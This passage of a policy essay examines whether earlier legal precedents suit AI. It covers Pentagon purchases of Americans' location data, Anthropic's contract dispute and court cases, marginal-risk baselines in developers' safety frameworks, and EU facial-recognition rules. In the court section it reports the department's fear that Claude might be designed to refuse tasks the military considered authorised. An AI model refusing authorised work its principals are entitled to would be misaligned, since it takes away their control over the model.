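The purchases are well documented. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil liberties groups in support of Anthropic, draws partly on the agencies' own letters and memos. The Defense Intelligence Agency bought location data from smartphones in the United States and stored it in a separate database, which its staff could search with internal approval. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a product that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see which phones were inside it, and follow one of them elsewhere. Several other parts of the department bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

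The military may not have used all of this heavily. In a January 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it had approved searches of its American location data only five times in two and a half years. That supports the department's claim of restraint. But an internal approval rule is easy to relax, and nobody could tell from so few searches how well the rule would work if staff wanted thousands.

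The ACLU and CDT argue that AI makes such surveillance "not merely a degree more efficient" but far more comprehensive and intrusive. For example, software can match anonymous phone trails to people much faster than an analyst can. They are claiming a difference in kind, which is plausible for the same reasons that applied to anonymous forum posts.

There is much less evidence that the Pentagon planned to use Claude this way. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites reporting in The Atlantic that the Pentagon wanted to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and search queries. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (Nazzaro, 2026) reports that Michael called the suggestion "crazy" and said the Pentagon was "not the FBI". It also quotes a Georgetown University analyst who thought it unlikely, given the restrictions in US law. But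 the dispute was about what the contract would permit, and a contract can remain in force after the officials who signed it have left.

### The supply-chain designation

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

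Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The statute Hegseth cited in the formal letter defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

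OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours and soon amended it after a backlash. The added wording, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published, bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased personal data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. So the department accepted a clause about purchased data, although it had insisted that the law was enough. It is less clear how much the clause restrains the department. EFF, a digital rights group, objects to the word "deliberate" because agencies often pick up information about Americans incidentally.

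### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two procurement statutes, and challenges under one of them go directly to an appeals court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. In its written justification, a four-page memo, the department warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has deployed it. The day after the date on the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting Anthropic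 of sabotage.

In Washington, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, who had also sided with the government over SAVE, wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but it had not decided by 20 November.

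Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, and neither settles whether an agency may use AI to analyse purchased data on millions of Americans.

The best argument for the Pentagon is about who should decide how the military uses AI. AFPI, a think tank that supports the administration, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but may not become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Michael said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the department phone the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage terms, but a general could still reasonably dislike having to phone a company for an exception.

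This is a good reason for elected officials to write the rules, but it doesn't show that they have written adequate ones. Amodei himself told CBS News that the matter was "Congress's job". In 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required agencies to get a court order before buying many kinds of personal data from brokers. The Senate never voted on it.

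### "Earlier technologies turned out fine"

A second kind of precedent is historical. People have predicted disaster from many new machines, and most of those predictions were wrong. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the most careful version of the comparison. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can control, and that it will change society through the same slow process as earlier tools. The word doesn't mean trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

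Forecasts often confuse three stages: researchers invent better methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations adopt the products. Adoption takes longest because staff have to learn new skills, managers have to reorganise work, and regulators have to decide what is safe. Hospitals, for example, cannot trust a tool just because it does well in a laboratory test. Since slow adoption gives governments time to respond to real problems, drastic rules based on speculation could do more harm than good.

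The main historical example comes from economist Paul David's 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer," which asked why computers had not yet made businesses much more productive. David compared computers to electric motors. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first commercial power stations opened, motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. They took about another 20 years to reach half.

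Steam factories had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to each machine. The machines that needed the most power stood near the engine, and if the shaft stopped, every machine stopped. Many owners who adopted electricity replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts. They saved some fuel, but the factory worked as it had before. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. Productivity rose quickly in the 1920s.

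The history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the pace, but it also suggests that judging a technology by its first years is risky. An inspector who visited a factory in 1905 could have correctly reported that electricity had replaced another source of power and changed little else. By 1925 the same report would have been badly wrong. Westin and Baker may have visited organisations at a similar stage of computerisation in 1972, when they found that old files had been put on computers and the old rules kept.

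Some uses of AI don't have to wait for a new building, and the final step can be quick when an authority has spent years preparing an old system. Hong Kong's police, for example, had bought many cameras with facial recognition built in, so they mainly still needed central computing power.

Narayanan and Kapoor list mass surveillance and concentration of power among the risks that would matter most if AI is a normal technology. An official who cites them to show that AI needs no new surveillance rules is misapplying an argument about the speed of change to a question about power.

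### Why old privacy alarms faded

Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn describe a recurring pattern in "The Privacy Panic Cycle" (2015), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies. They argue that campaigners and journalists raise alarm about a new device, public fear peaks, and people then learn what the device does and stop worrying. In the meantime, legislators may pass rules that delay useful products. Castro and McQuinn trace the pattern back to the portable camera.

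Many past alarms faded. An alarm can fade because the fear was wrong, because a rule dealt with the problem, or because people got used to the harm. Only the first reason shows that a similar alarm today needs no response.

| Alarm | What people feared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kodak's portable cameras, from 1888 | Strangers would take and exploit their pictures | New York restricted commercial use of portraits in 1903, and other states followed |
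| Hidden microphones, 1960s | Anyone could bug a home or office | Congress banned most private bugging, and the sale of bugging devices, in 1968 |
| Caller ID, around 1990 | Businesses and violent ex-partners would learn a caller's number | Regulators made phone companies offer free number blocking in the mid-1990s |
| Radio tags in clothing, around 2003 | Shops would track customers by what they wore | Shops mostly used the tags to count stock |

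The camera case shows how a rule can make an earlier fear look silly. Around 1900, a flour company printed about 25,000 advertisements with a portrait of a young woman, Abigail Roberson, without her consent. She sued, and in 1902 New York's highest court ruled against her by four to three because it found no right to privacy in existing law. Many people were outraged, and the next year the state legislature made it illegal to use someone's picture for advertising without written consent. People had exaggerated the danger that any amateur with a camera would ruin lives, but they were right to fear commercial exploitation until the law changed.

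Radio tags fit Castro and McQuinn's account much better. Campaigners called for boycotts of shops that planned to use the tags. The tracking the campaigners predicted mostly did not happen, although Congress never passed a general law against it. A broad ban in 2003 would have made stock-keeping more expensive and protected few people.

Four cases cannot show how often alarms are right, particularly since someone could choose four others. A list of past panics is also biased towards mistaken warnings, because people don't usually call a warning a panic after it comes true. When the US government introduced Social Security numbers in the 1930s, critics feared the numbers would become a general means of identification. From 1946 to 1972 the cards carried the words "not for identification". Banks, employers and universities used the number to identify people anyway, and SAVE now uses it to check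 voters.

### "It adds little to what exists"

The idea of marginal risk, meaning the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, gives the third kind of precedent a more exact form. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for measuring it in "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024). They were writing about AI models that anyone can download and modify. Their method has six steps:

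1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Assess the risk that exists without the new model.
3. Assess the defences that exist without it.
4. Find evidence of how much risk the model adds, after allowing for both.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

This method corrects the common mistake of judging an AI's risk without considering what people could already do without it. A chatbot that explains how a dangerous germ spreads may sound alarming, but it adds little if a library book explains it equally well. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the method to earlier studies of misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most had skipped some of the steps. People who disagreed about how dangerous the models were had often examined different steps.

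The result of a marginal risk test depends heavily on which tools count as existing. Suppose a company may release a model if it raises an attacker's chance of success by less than two percentage points over what is already available. If ten models in a row each add 1.5 points, every one passes, although together they raise the chance by 15 points. The test is open to the heap argument because its baseline rises with each release. If the company instead compared each model with the tools available before the first release, the second model would fail because it would be three points above that baseline.

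AI developers' safety frameworks have used both fixed and moving baselines. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for judging whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Because that date is fixed, OpenAI cannot justify a new model's added risk by comparing it with last year's model. But the framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

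Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in 2025. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to a danger that a competitor was already creating. In a new version in February 2026, it separated the measures it would take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Under its 2025 framework, Meta assessed whether its model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so an ability could matter less once another company's model had it.

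It is somewhat reasonable to judge a model by the risk it adds to what is already available. If anyone can download a dangerous model, a company that withholds a similar one protects few people and loses customers. But when five companies reason this way, the least careful of them sets the standard for the others. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring two figures for every release, one for the risk it adds compared with the latest products and one for the risk it adds compared with the products of a fixed year.

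The same choice arises with cameras. Facial recognition in Hong Kong looks like a small change compared with the camera network of 2026, but a large one compared with the trial of 2024.

### The line the European Union drew

Legislators can depart from the nearest precedent. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats live facial recognition by police in public places differently from ordinary CCTV and bans it, with exceptions. The Act's term, "real-time remote biometric identification", also covers recognition by other bodily features, such as the way someone walks. The Act's preamble says such systems can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining protests.

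| | Live identification by police | Retrospective identification by police |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned in public places | Allowed, as a high-risk use |
| Permitted purposes | Finding particular victims or missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, finding suspects in listed serious crimes | Searches linked to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of a crime, or a particular missing person |
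| Who approves | A court or independent authority, beforehand | A court or administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours |
| Main exception to approval | Police may start in an emergency if they apply within 24 hours | None needed to identify an unknown suspect at first from evidence of the crime |
| Start date | February 2025 | December 2027, after a postponement |

Police can use the exceptions for live identification only if their own country has passed a law that allows it. London's watchlists would probably break these rules because they include people whom officers stop only to check that they are obeying court orders.

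The rules in the right-hand column were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU agreed to postpone most of its rules for high-risk systems to give companies and authorities more time to prepare. The ban on live identification will now have applied for 34 months before the Act's approval rule for retrospective searches takes effect, 16 months longer than planned. Until then, data protection law still covers those searches.

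The Act's distinction between live and retrospective searches depends partly on time. Officers who get an alert while someone is still in front of the camera can stop that person, which they cannot do a week later. But searching a month of footage can reveal more about a person's life than a single live match. The drafters partly recognized this and prohibited retrospective searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. They also counted short delays as live so that police could not avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes.

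In Hungary, the legality of police facial recognition may depend on whether it counts as live or retrospective under the EU's AI Act. In March 2025, the Hungarian parliament passed a law, aimed at the Budapest Pride march, that made it an offence to attend certain banned assemblies and let police use facial recognition to identify people who committed minor offences. Civil liberties groups argued that the system worked quickly enough to count as live, which would make its use for such offences illegal. The Act restricts retrospective systems less.

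The Act also leaves out systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon would therefore fall largely outside it.

### The law of the horse

Legislators can also err by treating every new tool as unprecedented. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that its subject made no more sense than "the law of the horse". Courts hear cases about horse sales, horse kicks and bad veterinary care. He argued that a course collecting these cases would teach students less than courses on contracts and negligence, which apply well beyond horses. He also thought that lawyers' predictions about new technology were usually wrong, so laws that relied on them would be poor.

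A law written specifically for AI may work less well than a general one. If a landlord refuses tenants because of their race, it should make no difference whether the landlord used a language model, a spreadsheet or a pencil. A special AI law might let the landlord argue that the software does not meet the law's definition of AI. It might also go out of date within a year, while a general ban on discrimination would still apply.

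Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in "The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach" (1999) that social norms, prices and physical obstacles regulate behaviour alongside law. Surden later made a similar argument about privacy. Lessig counted the design of a computer system among the obstacles. A legislator who looks only at the law can miss the norm, price or obstacle that actually constrained people's behaviour.

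One of his examples was pornography. Many American states banned its sale to children, and the bans worked fairly well in shops, partly because a shop assistant can see that a customer is ten, and a disguise would probably not hide it. Website operators in the 1990s could not see their visitors, so the same bans were far less effective online, even though their wording had not changed.

Easterbrook's advice works when a general rule was enough by itself, as with the landlord. Lessig's reply matters when the rule relied on a practical limit, such as the child's difficulty in hiding their age. Neither is a reason to treat all AI the same way.

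### Testing a precedent

Lessig's point suggests a test for anyone who wants to carry the treatment of an earlier case over to AI:

1. What made the earlier case acceptable?
2. Was it a written rule or a practical limit?
3. Does AI remove it?
4. If so, what could replace it?

In the Pentagon dispute, the precedent is that agencies may buy and read data that private companies can buy. Those who knew about this could tolerate it because agencies mostly looked for particular people or places, had too few analysts to study everybody in the data, and had some internal rules, like the approval that the Defense Intelligence Agency required.

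The approval requirement is a written rule that still works if the agency keeps it, but the shortage of analysts is a practical limit that software can weaken. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that an analyst needs two hours to work out who owns a phone from its movements and other records, and that software can do it for $2. For 100 million phones, analysts would need 200 million hours, or a year's work for 100,000 people, while software would cost $200 million. Ordinary software had already removed part of this limit before language models arrived, because it could match a phone's usual night-time location to an address. AI removes much of the rest because it can also read what people write and combine it with where they go.

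Americans therefore need a new safeguard if they are to keep the protection that a shortage of analysts gave them. Anthropic's clause was a weak candidate. Lin noted that the company could not see how the department used Claude or enforce its terms by technical means. A rival could also offer looser terms, and Anthropic could change its mind. Congress could instead require a warrant to buy such data, as the House bill would have done for many kinds of it, or require a judge's approval before an agency searches purchased data about Americans. Either law would bind every supplier and agency it covered, and would address the objection that a private company should not set limits for the military. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on phone location data may help, but that case concerned data that police obtained from Google with a warrant, and agencies can argue that buying data is different.

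The precedent still holds for most of what the department does with Claude. When an officer uses Claude to summarise a maintenance manual or plan a convoy, the rules on military orders and spending apply as they did before. Anthropic accepted this too, since it objected to only two uses.

Robocalls are a clearer case in which an old rule still applies. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A 1991 statute already required callers to get people's consent before making most calls with "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that the statute covers voices made with AI.

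In this case, an existing statute already covered the new technology. Congress passed it because machines had removed an earlier practical limit, the cost of paying people to dial and talk. A cloned voice is more convincing than a recording from 1991, but the caller still needs consent, however the voice was produced. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2025, trial judges do not have to follow the commission's reading of the statute, so one of them could disagree, but few are likely to because the statute's wording fits cloned voices so well.
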